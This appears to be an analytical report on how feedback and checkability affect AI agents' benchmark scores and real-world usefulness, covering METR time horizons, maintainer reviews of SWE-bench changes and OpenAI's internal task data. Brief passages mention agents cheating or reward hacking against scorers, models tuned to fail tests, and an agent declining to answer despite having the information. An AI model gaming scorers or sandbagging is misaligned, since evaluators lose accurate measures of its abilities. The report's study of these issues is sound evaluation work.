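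The explanations may also work together. A model trained mostly on tasks with scorers may learn to try something, measure the result and adjust, which is useful on MirrorCode. On a task without a scorer, the same model may have little practice in deciding what to do, and may polish the parts it can check while failing to fix a poor overall plan.

### Looking for the effect inside METR's suite

Some tasks in METR's earlier suite give better feedback than others, so researchers can compare how agents perform on them. Kwa and colleagues did this in 2025 by giving each task a messiness score, with one point for each of 16 properties it has. One property is the lack of any way to check the work. Others include limited resources, mistakes that the agent can't undo and surroundings that change while it works.

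Agents did worse on messier tasks than the tasks' length would predict, and each extra point of messiness lowered the average success rate by roughly 8%. But agents improved at a similar rate on the messier and less messy halves of the suite, so the gap didn't seem to be widening.

If agents' time horizon is shorter on messy tasks than on clean ones but grows at the same rate, they reach any given horizon on messy tasks later. For example, if the messy horizon is always a quarter of the clean one, the delay is two doublings, or about seven months at 3.6 months per doubling. If research judgement followed the same pattern, agents would fairly soon do as well at it as they do at software tasks today.

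That extrapolation is risky, because even METR's messier tasks are not very messy. The average messiness score was 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored more than 8. Kwa and colleagues estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. The analysis also can't isolate the effect of feedback, because feedback is only part of the combined score.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues more narrowly that agents do best on software engineering tasks that are easy and cheap to verify and don't require many new ideas. Because his claim combines subject, feedback and originality, an agent's success on such tasks doesn't show which matters most.

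A researcher with access to METR's task data tested this idea and several related ones in 2026. GPT-5.4 explored the environment of each HCAST and RE-Bench task with the agent's own tools and rated the task on about 25 factors. These included whether an agent could check its exact score any number of times, whether it could estimate its score in some other way, and whether the task resembled those that models probably train on.

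The researcher then compared each model's success rate with the rate that its time-horizon curve predicted. If the curve predicts 60% for a two-hour task and the model succeeds 80% of the time, the task is 20 percentage points easier for the model than its length suggests. The researcher averaged these differences over four models (Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex) and looked for factors that explained them.

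The three factors the researcher had named in advance as the most promising had small and uncertain effects, one of them in the opposite direction to what was expected. One of the three was whether a task had a good way to estimate the score and also needed no new ideas, which is close to Greenblatt's description without the restriction to software. In the wider set, the only factor to reach statistical significance was whether an agent could solve the task by combining approaches it already knew. It was barely significant, and only on one of several measures. With so many factors, this result could be due to chance.

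These findings count against a large effect of checkability within METR's suite, but they are weaker evidence about work outside it. Every task in the suite has an automatic scorer, even if the agent can't use it, so somebody was able to define success exactly. The suite has no tasks like choosing a research direction, where the goal is hard to define. If feedback matters mainly for such tasks, this analysis couldn't have detected the effect.

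Errors in the data could also hide a real effect. Cheating runs count as failures, so a task with a convenient visible score may look hard only because agents cheat on it. Human times are imprecise, and a task whose length is overestimated looks unusually easy for agents. GPT-5.4 gave yes-or-no ratings for properties that often come in degrees. The researcher still believes agents are much stronger on some kinds of task than others, and suspects the main causes are similarity to training and the chance to improve a solution in small steps.

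The messiness analysis did find an effect on many of the same tasks. It used older models, and agents may have become better at handling mess since early 2025. It also added up 16 properties, and a sum can reveal a pattern even when each property has only a slight influence. The results may be compatible, but together they give little support to the idea that feedback alone explains where agents succeed.

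### Choosing experiments and choosing questions

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) found that one recent model was good at deciding which experiments to run, which is evidence against the idea that agents generally have poor judgement. The benchmark consists of eight new, open-ended problems that resemble research at leading AI companies.

The model under test acts as a Researcher, which designs experiments and draws conclusions. A separate coding agent, the same for every model, carries out the experiments and reports the results. This keeps a model from scoring well just because it is a better programmer. A run ends after 40 hours of computing on an H100, a type of AI chip, or 120 hours of elapsed time.

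Sherburn measures how much compute a model needs for experiments to match an expert. If an expert reaches a score with 40 chip-hours and a model reaches it with 20, the model has a multiplier of 2. Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, and compared the models with the best expert attempt on each.

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37, so its lead is probably real but could be small. Each problem had an average of three experts, and the model was compared with the best expert attempt, which makes the comparison harder for the model. An average model run cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's.

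The multiplier for leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Final scores, however, have doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of a change in pace. The two findings are compatible if extra experiments bring diminishing gains.

Suppose each doubling of computing adds five points to a score, and an expert finishes with 50 points after 40 chip-hours. A model with a multiplier of 2.3 reaches 50 points after about 17 chip-hours, but if it uses all 40, it finishes with only about 56 points. When progress is slow near the end of a run, a modest improvement in the final score corresponds to a large saving in computing, so Opus 5.5's advantage looks larger when measured in computing than it would if measured by the quality of the finished research.

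TasteVal weakens the claim that agents lack research judgement, but it doesn't contradict METR's conclusion about feedback. In TasteVal, the Researcher sees the result of each experiment before choosing the next. It also starts with a fixed problem, so it never has to decide whether the problem is worth solving. These conditions make it much easier to learn from mistakes than in METR's evaluation-design task.

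Models do worse when they have to judge an idea before anyone has tried it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asks models which of two AI safety research proposals is better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs on which the researchers had strong opinions.

Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers' preferences on 60% of the 92 pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Baig and colleagues estimate that another human researcher would agree on 77%. The model's score has a standard error of about five points, so Fable 5 was clearly below the human level and perhaps only slightly better than guessing.

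Experts in a small field can agree with each other and still be wrong, because they may follow the same fashions and have the same blind spots. They would then agree with each other more than a model would agree with them, even if the model were better at predicting which projects would succeed. To find out whether the experts or the model predict better, researchers would have to carry out both proposals in many pairs and compare the results.

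*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models' ideas with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than the published ones but mostly failed to pick better questions.

Feedback alone does not easily explain why agents succeed at designing studies, because a research plan has no test suite. A better explanation is that models were trained on many textbooks and published papers that show how to design a convincing study. Published papers show which questions researchers chose but reveal less about the ones they rejected, so models have fewer examples of bad choices to learn from.

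### Other reasons for the gap

Feedback and training aren't the only differences between MirrorCode and METR's judgement tasks. Several others could make agents look better on the checkable tasks or worse on the rest:

- **Subject:** MirrorCode is entirely about software, while grading philosophical arguments requires almost no programming. A model could be weak at philosophy for reasons that have nothing to do with feedback.
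- **Goals:** The original program in MirrorCode defines success exactly. A model that designs an evaluation has to infer what METR would find useful, and METR's staff know much more about that than the model does.
- **Standards:** A program accepts any solution that passes its tests, even if the code is ugly. A human judge may reject good work over a single serious flaw, or mark it down after guessing that a model wrote it.
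- **Cheating:** Undetected cheats raise scores on checkable tasks and widen the apparent gap.
- **Familiar material:** Many common software tools have public source code. A model may have seen a target program during training, even if it can't open the code during the test.
- **Human times:** METR estimated the lengths of many long tasks. If people would rebuild a program faster than the estimate says, agents' success on it is less impressive.

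Some of these could also make the gap in ability look smaller in the published results than it really is. A human judge might be impressed by fluent writing and overlook an empty idea, while MirrorCode fails a program for one wrong character in its output.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar gap between METR's tasks and work inside the company, but the tasks differ as well as the feedback.

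### Testing the same tasks with and without feedback

Researchers could remove most of these confounders by giving agents the same tasks under different feedback conditions. The subject, goal, standard and the model's training would all stay the same.

MirrorCode would suit an experiment that varies the feedback agents get on the same tasks. One group of agents could have the documentation, the original program and the example tests, as they do now. A second group could have everything except the tests, and a third only the documentation. Removing the tests might make little difference, because agents can create new ones by running the original program. Without the program as well, they would have to rely on their own reading of the documentation.

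The documentation would have to describe the program completely. Otherwise, agents in the last group would fail because nobody had told them what the program should do, and the experiment would measure the effect of missing instructions instead of missing feedback.

METR's conclusion compares agents with experts, so the experiment would need people as well. Suppose it produced these success rates:

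| | With feedback | Without feedback | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 70% | 45% | 25 points |
| Experts | 70% | 60% | 10 points |

If agents lost 25 points without clear feedback and experts lost only 10, that would be good evidence that agents depend more on feedback than experts do. If experts also lost 25 points, the tasks would just be harder for everyone without feedback.

Time horizons need the same care. If a task takes experts 10 hours with feedback and 20 without it, the time-horizon curve for an agent with a 15-hour horizon and a slope of β = 0.6 predicts a 59% success rate on the 10-hour version and 44% on the 20-hour version. The longer human time alone would explain this 15-point drop, so only a larger drop would show that removing feedback hurts the agent's performance more than people's.

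Researchers could also add feedback to tasks that normally lack it. One group of models could receive short expert comments every few hours while designing an evaluation, and a second group could work for the same time without them. If the experts named specific flaws, they would give the models some of their own judgement along with the feedback. Giving each draft only a rating would avoid much of this problem, but the models would learn less from it.

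Neither version would fully separate the effect of feedback from that of training. A model that has practised thousands of coding tasks may do well without a scorer, while a model new to a subject may be unable to use even excellent feedback. Comparing familiar and unfamiliar tasks, each with and without feedback, would show how much the effect of feedback depends on practice. AI companies could best run this comparison because they know which tasks they trained their models on.

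## Do benchmark scores carry over to real work?

Benchmark scores only partly carry over to real work. Software maintainers would reject about half of the code changes that pass the tests in a popular benchmark, and agents at OpenAI finish fewer than half of their two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. Both results are well below what benchmark scores suggest, although some of the gap may come from differences in measurement.

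### Working code that nobody could merge

In August 2025, METR scored the same work using both tests and expert judgement. The 18 tasks were real issues from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. The projects' maintainers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours to resolve each issue, averaging 1.3 hours.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the issues in a basic scaffold without seeing the maintainers' tests. It passed all the tests for an issue 38% of the time (±19 percentage points). METR then reviewed 15 of the submissions by hand and judged that the projects couldn't add any of them to their code without substantial extra work.

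| Problem | Submissions that failed the tests (11) | Submissions that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests for the new code | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or incorrect documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

Apart from failures in the core function, the problems were about as common in submissions that passed the tests as in those that failed. Every submission had at least three of the five kinds of problem. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 42 minutes to make a submission mergeable. For submissions that had passed the tests, the average was 26 minutes, a third of the time the original work took. METR calls these estimates very rough.

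The tasks don't seem to have been unusually hard for the agent. METR's time horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 59 minutes. With a slope of β = 0.6, the curve predicts a 44% success rate on a 1.3-hour task, close to the 38% that METR measured with tests. Success fell to zero only when METR applied the stricter standard.

Zero out of 15 is compatible with a true merge rate of up to about 18%. The evidence is much weaker for submissions that pass the tests, because METR reviewed only four. If maintainers accepted half of such submissions, METR would still have a 6% chance of seeing all four rejected. Both projects also have very high standards for testing and documentation, which many smaller projects don't share.

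### Maintainers review SWE-bench solutions

METR had judged those submissions itself. For a larger study, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), it recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.) The maintainers reviewed 296 changes written by five models, from an early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests.

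The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. They either accepted it or asked for revisions and gave their reasons. METR asked them not to reject a change for lacking tests, because nobody had prompted the agents to write any. This made the standard easier to meet than in the 2025 comparison. The tasks were also smaller, with human solutions changing about 17 lines of code on average, compared with more than 500 in the earlier study.

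As a control, the maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written solutions that their projects had already merged. They accepted only 68%, so METR divided the acceptance rates for AI-written changes by 0.68. For example, a model whose work the maintainers accept 34% of the time gets an adjusted score of 50%.

The models passed the tests on about 56% of the 95 issues, while maintainers would have merged their changes on about 21%. Adjusting for the maintainers' inconsistency raises the merge rate to roughly 31%. METR puts the average gap after this adjustment at 24 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.7. About half of the changes that passed the tests would therefore have failed review.

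That adjustment depends on a control group of only 47 reviews, so the 68% acceptance rate for human work has a margin of error of about 13 points, which METR's confidence intervals leave out. If the true rate were 55%, a model with a raw rate of 34% would score 62% after adjustment, and if it were 81%, the model would score 42%. The human solutions had also already been reviewed and revised before they were merged, whereas the agents submitted a single attempt. The control therefore shows how strict the maintainers are, but it doesn't compare agents and people working under the same conditions.

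Rejections for style can't explain the whole gap. Some changes that passed the tests didn't fix the reported problem, and others broke unrelated code. When METR lowered the standard to count any change a maintainer rated as more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, the results were very similar. About 85% of the human solutions met that standard.

Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* says that developers write the tests in a pull request to check one particular solution, so the tests can be too strict for other valid solutions. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". To look for wrongly rejected work, METR had maintainers review 31 changes that had failed the tests. They found valid work on only one of 27 issues. Because the sample is so small, the true share could be as high as 19%, but correcting for METR's estimate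 of that share hardly changed the results.

It is unclear whether the gap is growing. Adjusted merge rates rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. The difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only models that had been the best available at their release. On the scikit-learn project, adjusted merge rates rose faster than test scores. The newest model in the study was more than a year old by December 2026, and later models may write more acceptable code.

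### What this does to a time horizon

A gap of 24 points can shorten a time horizon considerably. The agent in the earlier example has a horizon of eight hours and a slope of β = 0.6. If its merge rate is 24 points below its test score at every task length, its merge rate is 50% when its test score is 74%, which is on tasks of about 2.4 hours.

The effect is larger if maintainers reject a fixed share of the work that passes. If they accept 55% of it, the agent has to pass the tests 91% of the time to reach a 50% merge rate, and its horizon drops to about 34 minutes. If they accept exactly half, the agent reaches a 50% merge rate only if it always passes the tests, so its horizon falls to zero.

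The maintainers' reviews are compatible with any of these assumptions, because most SWE-bench tasks are too short to show whether rejection becomes more common on tasks that take people eight hours or more. A large change might give an agent more chances to break a project's conventions, but a long task might also give it more time to learn them. The reviews are good evidence that a horizon based on tests is too long for work that has to pass review, but they don't give a correction factor for METR's suite.

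### OpenAI's research tasks

Records of actual use avoid the problem of choosing benchmark tasks, because employees choose the work. In November 2026, OpenAI published estimates of how often its agents complete research tasks without human intervention. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), between March and October the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

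In its earlier report, in September, OpenAI used an AI agent to classify the outcome of each task. It counted only tasks for which it could find a "ground truth outcome" and left out those with uncertain results. It updated this method for the November comparison, so the two sets of figures may not be comparable.

Leaving out uncertain outcomes could change the results substantially. Suppose agents attempt 100 tasks, and 40 clearly succeed, 40 clearly fail and 20 are uncertain. The published success rate would be 50% (40 of the 80 clear outcomes), but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. Tasks with clear outcomes also most resemble benchmark tasks, so measuring only those could make agents look better than they are on the rest of a researcher's work.

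Requiring no intervention can, by contrast, understate what an agent can do. If a researcher interrupts an agent to add a new request or to save time, the task may no longer count as a success, even if the agent would have finished it alone. The September report found that people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks of the previous six months, so counting only tasks finished without intervention would exclude most of those successes.

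Success also varied greatly with the kind of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports 79% success for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs and serves models. An average over all research tasks therefore depends heavily on which tasks people give the agents.

Anthropic uses a looser measure, the share of work that Claude "leads". The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision, so a task could count even if a researcher corrected Claude along the way. The measure also relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

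### A gap of 33 to 41 times

Some observers see figures like OpenAI's as evidence that time horizons greatly overstate what agents can do. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the task lengths at which agents succeed 80% of the time. He finds that, for the same models, benchmark-based horizons are 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those from Google's.

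Naam attributes the gap mainly to the choice of tasks. A benchmark needs tasks that a program can mark as a success or a failure, so its designers favour clearly defined problems over the messier work people do in companies. He notes that METR has been working to make its tasks more realistic.

In his comparison for September, he estimates the leading benchmark-based horizon at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times the central estimate for OpenAI and 177 times the one for Google. The central estimates are therefore about 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. If the 33-fold comparison uses the same 12 minutes, the benchmark-based horizon for OpenAI's own models is about 6.6 hours.

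OpenAI's two published success rates for October lead to a similar result. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint of the two-to-four-hour band is about 2.8 hours, and the midpoint of the next band is 5.7 hours. A logistic curve through the two success rates at these midpoints gives the following horizons.

| Month | Success, 2–4 hours | Success, 4–8 hours | Implied 50% horizon | Implied 80% horizon |
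|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 23% | 13% | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October | 46% | 35% | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |

These figures are rough, especially the 80% horizons, which are far below the shorter band. But 16 minutes is close enough to 12 to suggest that Naam read the company data fairly.

The gap looks larger at 80% reliability than at 50%. METR's 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than its 50% horizons, so an 80% horizon of 6.6 hours corresponds to a 50% horizon of roughly 33 hours, about 15 times OpenAI's implied 2.2 hours. Naam's argument that progress at OpenAI is much slower than benchmarks suggest also depends on the reliability level. OpenAI's implied 80% horizon barely moved between March and October, while its 50% horizon doubled about every five months. METR estimates a doubling time of 3.6 months for its own tasks.

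Comparing success rates makes the gap easier to interpret. An agent with an 80% horizon of 6.6 hours and a slope of β = 0.6 should succeed on about 89% of 2.8-hour tasks and 82% of 5.7-hour tasks. OpenAI reported success rates of 46% and 35%. Agents at work therefore succeed about half as often as the benchmark curve predicts, a serious shortfall that still sounds much less dramatic than a factor of 33.

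A stricter standard could explain much of that. If people accepted only 55% of the work that passed a benchmark's tests, as in METR's maintainer review, the predicted rates would drop to 49% and 45%. The match with OpenAI's figures may be a coincidence, since the maintainers reviewed older models' work on much smaller tasks. Still, the calculation shows that there can be a large gap in horizons without agents being useless at most real work.

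### Three objections to the comparison

#### Reconstructed horizons

For the benchmark side of his comparison, Naam uses time horizons that forecasters reconstructed from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that combines results from many benchmarks, rather than running each model on METR's tasks. The reconstruction adds its own error to the error in METR's horizons. It could plausibly be off by a factor of two or three, but that would still leave a gap of at least a factor of ten.

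Who is being timed could matter more. METR bases its task lengths on how long people new to a project take. On issues in METR's own code, such people took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. OpenAI groups its tasks by the estimated time a human would need. If that human is a researcher who already knows OpenAI's code, a three-hour task at OpenAI might take one of METR's participants 15 hours or more.

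Dividing 33 by 5 leaves a gap of about 6.6, and dividing it by 18 leaves a gap of less than 2. The range of 5 to 18 comes from a few issues in one organisation's code, so it is a poor basis for an exact correction. But these factors are large enough that the 33 is not a pure measure of how much harder real work is.

Naam also considers whether Anthropic might be far ahead of the companies whose data he uses. This would matter much more for the 133-fold gap, which compares the best benchmark result with OpenAI's internal data, than for the 33-fold gap, which uses matched models.

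#### Changing choices of task

EconoTimes reports that OpenAI, discussing its own figures, warned that researchers may choose different tasks for agents as the agents improve. If researchers learn which tasks agents do well and hand over more of those, the success rate rises even if the models stay the same. If they start assigning more ambitious tasks, the rate can stay flat or fall even as the models improve.

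Moving a tenth of all tasks from serving code, which has a 25% success rate, to monitoring, which has a 79% rate, would raise the overall rate by 5.4 points. About 43% of all tasks would have to move to explain the whole 23-point rise in the two-to-four-hour band. A shift that large seems unlikely within one band, but several smaller shifts could explain part of the rise.

The tasks may also have become more ambitious, since OpenAI wrote in September that researchers were delegating more high-level and long tasks than before. This may have held the success rate down, which would make the company data a poor guide to how fast the models are improving. It gives less reason to doubt the size of the gap in October, because people already avoid giving agents tasks they expect to fail, and a random sample of research work would probably produce an even lower success rate.

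#### Impossible tasks

Some tasks that researchers delegate may be impossible. A researcher might ask for a speed-up that the hardware can't provide, or forget to give the agent access to a file it needs. METR, by contrast, checks its tasks and usually removes or repairs broken ones. The next table corrects OpenAI's October figures for different shares of impossible tasks, assuming the share is the same in both bands.

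| Impossible tasks | Success on the rest, 2–4 hours | Success on the rest, 4–8 hours | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 46% | 35% | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |
| 10% | 51% | 39% | 3.0 hours | 26 minutes |
| 20% | 58% | 44% | 4.1 hours | 44 minutes |
| 30% | 66% | 50% | 5.7 hours | 77 minutes |

If a fifth of the tasks were impossible, the 80% horizon on the others would be almost three times as long as the uncorrected one. An 80% horizon is especially sensitive to impossible tasks because an agent that can't complete a fifth of its tasks must complete all the others to reach 80%.

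This correction is right if the aim is to measure what agents can do. It is less useful to a company that wants to know how much work it can delegate, because that work includes impossible and badly specified requests. A good human researcher would often notice the problem and ask for the missing file or propose a more realistic goal. An agent that silently fails is less useful than that researcher, even though neither could have completed the task as requested.

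The objections can also be combined. If OpenAI's researchers would do the tasks five times as fast as METR's participants and a fifth of the tasks are impossible, the 33-fold gap shrinks to about 2.5-fold. OpenAI's data don't directly support either assumption, so the gap may still be real. But because its size depends so much on these assumptions, Naam's figures are better evidence that benchmark horizons don't apply directly to company work than of how far off those horizons are.

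### Productivity is a different quantity

An agent's success rate alone doesn't determine whether it saves people time. Suppose a task takes a researcher T hours by hand, an agent completes it with probability p, and instructing the agent and checking its result takes c hours. If the researcher has to start again after every failure, delegating takes c + (1 − p)T hours on average. Delegating saves time whenever c is less than pT, even if the agent fails most of its tasks.

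For a three-hour task and a 46% success rate, delegating saves time on average only if instructions and checking take less than about 83 minutes. If they take 30 minutes, the average time falls from three hours to just over two. If they take two hours, perhaps because the code is hard to review, the average rises to 3.6 hours. A test suite measures the success rate but not the time spent on instructions and checking.

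The best direct evidence comes from METR's 2025 randomised trial of experienced open-source developers. The trial randomised when developers could use AI tools, which avoids the main problem with ordinary usage data, that people choose AI for the tasks that suit it. The developers worked more slowly with AI. METR and other experts were surprised, partly because the best models at the time could complete 40% to 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified on their own.

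METR's 2025 comparison of tests and manual review used issues from the same trial and suggests a possible explanation for the slowdown. Code that passes the tests but needs another 26 minutes of repair saves much less time than its score suggests, and the developer has to read it before finding out what to repair. But METR's rough estimates don't fully account for a slowdown. Submissions that failed the tests would have taken about 48 minutes to fix on average, which is less than the 1.3 hours the original work took. To cause a slowdown, prompting, waiting and reviewing would have to take longer than the roughly 30 minutes left.

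The trial also studied developers who knew their projects very well and used early-2025 tools, which were far weaker than current agents. Its results don't show whether current agents slow such developers down. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the link between benchmark success and real-world impact as a subject of continuing research.

More recent evidence from AI companies suggests larger benefits, but it isn't experimental. The Rundown AI reports a survey of 101 people at OpenAI in which the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. To break even, the six people left on a team of ten would each have to do about 1.7 times as much work. People may misjudge such a trade when they don't have to make it, and employees of a company that sells agents may be unusually enthusiastic. The researchers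 OpenAI interviewed criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop".

At Anthropic, METR estimated that models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). It judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. If so, agents were already making researchers considerably more productive despite their failures. But the estimate relies on benchmark results, so it doesn't show whether research with less clearly defined goals has sped up as much.

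### Missing standards and missing abilities

A low acceptance rate can mean that an agent cannot do good work or that nobody told it what good work required. One reply to critics is that agents would meet the standards they miss if people asked for them or checked the work against them. For example, an agent that writes no documentation might write it well after one reminder.

METR expects that better prompting could resolve many of the quality problems that maintainers found. After the 2025 comparison, it suggested that prompts written for each project, with good examples, might narrow the gap. But it didn't rerun the tasks with such prompts in either study.

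Some existing results suggest that agents could overcome their problems with code quality. METR found that moving from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4 mostly turned failed tests into code that worked but had quality problems, and that Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality. Problems that shrink this much between two models are unlikely to be a permanent limit. OpenAI's September figures also show that people had intervened in most of the long tasks that agents completed. But a comment like "you forgot the edge case" gives the agent part of the solution as well as a reminder, so these successes don't show what a general instruction about quality would achieve.

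Other results count against blaming these failures on missing instructions. In METR's later study, maintainers ignored missing tests and still rejected about half of the changes. Missing tests were the most common problem among the passing submissions in 2025, but waiving that requirement would not have made any of the 15 submissions acceptable, because each had at least two other problems. Some rejected changes in the later study failed to fix the issue or broke other code. A competent developer would avoid those mistakes without being told, so limited ability or careless checking explains them better.

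Meeting every standard in the same submission is harder than meeting any one of them. If an agent has an 80% chance of meeting each of five independent standards, it meets all five only 33% of the time. Reminders that raised each chance to 95% would raise the overall rate to 77%. Instructions could make a large difference even if each one helps only a little, but the agent would have to follow all of them reliably.

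Maintainers can't always state their standards in advance either. They rejected 32% of the human-written solutions that their own projects had merged, so some of their decisions must depend on personal judgement or on standards that have changed. An agent could learn what a reviewer wants from their comments, as human contributors do. METR proposes letting both agents and people revise their changes after review, then comparing how long they take to finish. This would be a fairer test than judging the agent's first attempt.

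The reply is weakest for work where nobody can turn the standard into a checklist, such as designing evaluations for METR. Newsroom America reports that models given this work produced nothing the staff considered useful. The request already made usefulness the goal, but the models still had to work out what would make an evaluation useful.

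## How should feedback and scoring be designed?

Evaluators disagree about whether an agent should see its score while it works. The right choice depends on whether they want to know the most an agent could do, how useful it would be at work, or which of several models is better.

### The case for and against showing the score

An agent that gets no feedback may fail for reasons that have little to do with its ability. McFadyen and colleagues compare giving an agent a small budget and a single submission to testing a human expert under severe time pressure. The agent may also have to guess what the scorer rewards. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from AssistantBench, a set of web-research tasks whose prompt tells agents not to guess. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes declined to answer even after finding the right information, because it wasn't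 sure the information was enough. People rarely work without feedback, since programmers can run tests and colleagues comment on drafts.

Few workplaces have a scorer that is exact, instant and free. A colleague's comments take time and may be wrong, and a customer's reaction may arrive months later. An agent that does well on a benchmark by checking its score after every change could be much less useful in a job without such a scorer.

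*ArchEval v0.5* (2026), a computer architecture benchmark, supports this concern. It tested agents on the same 20 challenges in three settings. In the most helpful setting, agents could repeatedly test their designs in a simulator, and their average performance ranged from 1.00 to 1.75 times the baseline. In the hardest, they had no simulator and had to submit a design based on their own analysis and predictions, and performance dropped sharply. The most helpful setting also gave agents other help, so the missing simulator may not explain the whole drop.

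Some of the disagreement comes from confusing the scoring criteria with the score. An evaluator can tell an agent that its program must answer within 50 milliseconds and that missed defects count double, without revealing a score. If agents have to guess what counts, the evaluator can therefore write clearer instructions without opening the scorer to them.

McFadyen and colleagues consider feedback on correctness most realistic for work that already has an external check, such as running code or verifying a formal proof, and less realistic for open-ended expert reasoning.

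### Matching the feedback to the purpose

A risk assessment needs something close to an upper bound on a model's capabilities. Under METR's guidelines, such tests are meant to measure what a model could do after moderate further improvement. This matters because someone might modify a stolen model, many users might try different prompts, or a developer might have tuned the model to fail the test. The guidelines therefore let evaluators fix "spurious" failures, such as an agent submitting its answer unchecked with plenty of budget left, even during the final test.

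The same reasoning supports giving the agent generous feedback, because a determined user could build a scorer or pay an expert to check the agent's work. The final score should still come from held-out data, or the evaluator may mistake overfitting for a dangerous ability. Even then, the score isn't a strict upper limit on what the model can do, since somebody may find a better way to use it. METR called its guidelines informed guesses and had not yet run a full evaluation with them.

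To predict how useful an agent will be, an evaluator should give it the feedback it would get on the job. Shaked and Nagisetty suggest a simulated user who answers the agent's questions and revises requests as a scientist would. Designers would have to make sure the simulated user's replies were accurate, and runs would no longer be exactly repeatable.

Another approach is to measure directly how useful a model is to people. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study, randomly assigned participants to use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active working time to reduce the running time of a script that finetunes a model. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This method includes the time people spend instructing the model and checking its work.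 But running time is easy to measure, so the result may not carry over to work without a convenient score. The pilot also compared only the two models, so it doesn't show how much either one helps compared with no AI.

A benchmark that compares models needs to give them all the same feedback, but the ranking may hold only for that amount of feedback, as van Dijk and Vrkic's design problems showed. Publishing one ranking with feedback and another without would show readers which models depend on feedback most.

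### Controlling what the agent learns

The design options address different problems, so a benchmark usually needs several of them.

| Design option | Overfitting to the scorer | Reward hacking | Standards the scorer omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate held-out scorer | Exposes it | Exposes some | No help |
| Submission limit | Reduces it | Little help | No help |
| Coarser or noisier feedback | Reduces it | Little help | No help |
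| Scorer outside the workspace | No help | Prevents tampering | No help |
| Explicit rules | Little help | Reduces it | Helps if the rules state them |
| Transcript review | Little help | Exposes much of it | Little help |
| Rubric grading by a model | Depends on the rubric | Exposes some | Helps if the rubric includes them |
| Blind grading by experts | Little help | Exposes some | Exposes many |

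With a held-out scorer, the agent uses one score for guidance and the evaluator uses another for the result. In *AI4AI-Bench* (2026), agents spend four hours improving machine-learning code and can check a fast, approximate score as often as they like. The benchmark then keeps only the source code and discards any models the agent trained. On tasks that involve training, it runs the code from the beginning for up to 12 hours. An evaluation program fixed before the first run computes the final score.

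For feedback, *AI4AI-Bench* uses a faster substitute for the full evaluation, which would take longer than the four-hour working period allows. On some tasks, the substitute draws on the same collection of data as the final evaluation, so an agent could overfit to examples that also count towards its final score. Keeping the data separate avoids this but leaves fewer examples for the final evaluation, which makes the score less precise. If a designer has 10,000 labelled test examples and reserves half of them for feedback, the standard error of a final score near 80% rises from 0.40 to 0.57 percentage points.

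New examples may not be enough if they all test the same conditions. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a scorer that times a program for a graphics chip in isolation on one fixed input. An agent can write a program that looks fast on that test but breaks or slows down under other conditions. Running the program as part of a larger one, on held-out inputs of different sizes, would be more likely to expose these problems.

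A submission limit restricts how much the agent can learn about the scorer's data. It also encourages the agent to test its own work before submitting. But an agent can waste submissions on badly formatted files, which a format check that doesn't count toward the limit would prevent.

The designer must also decide which submission counts. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 36 long research and engineering tasks with feedback during the run. Depending on the model, the final score averaged 80% to 99% of the highest score in the run. Counting the best submission would hide these losses, which matter to a user who receives only the last version.

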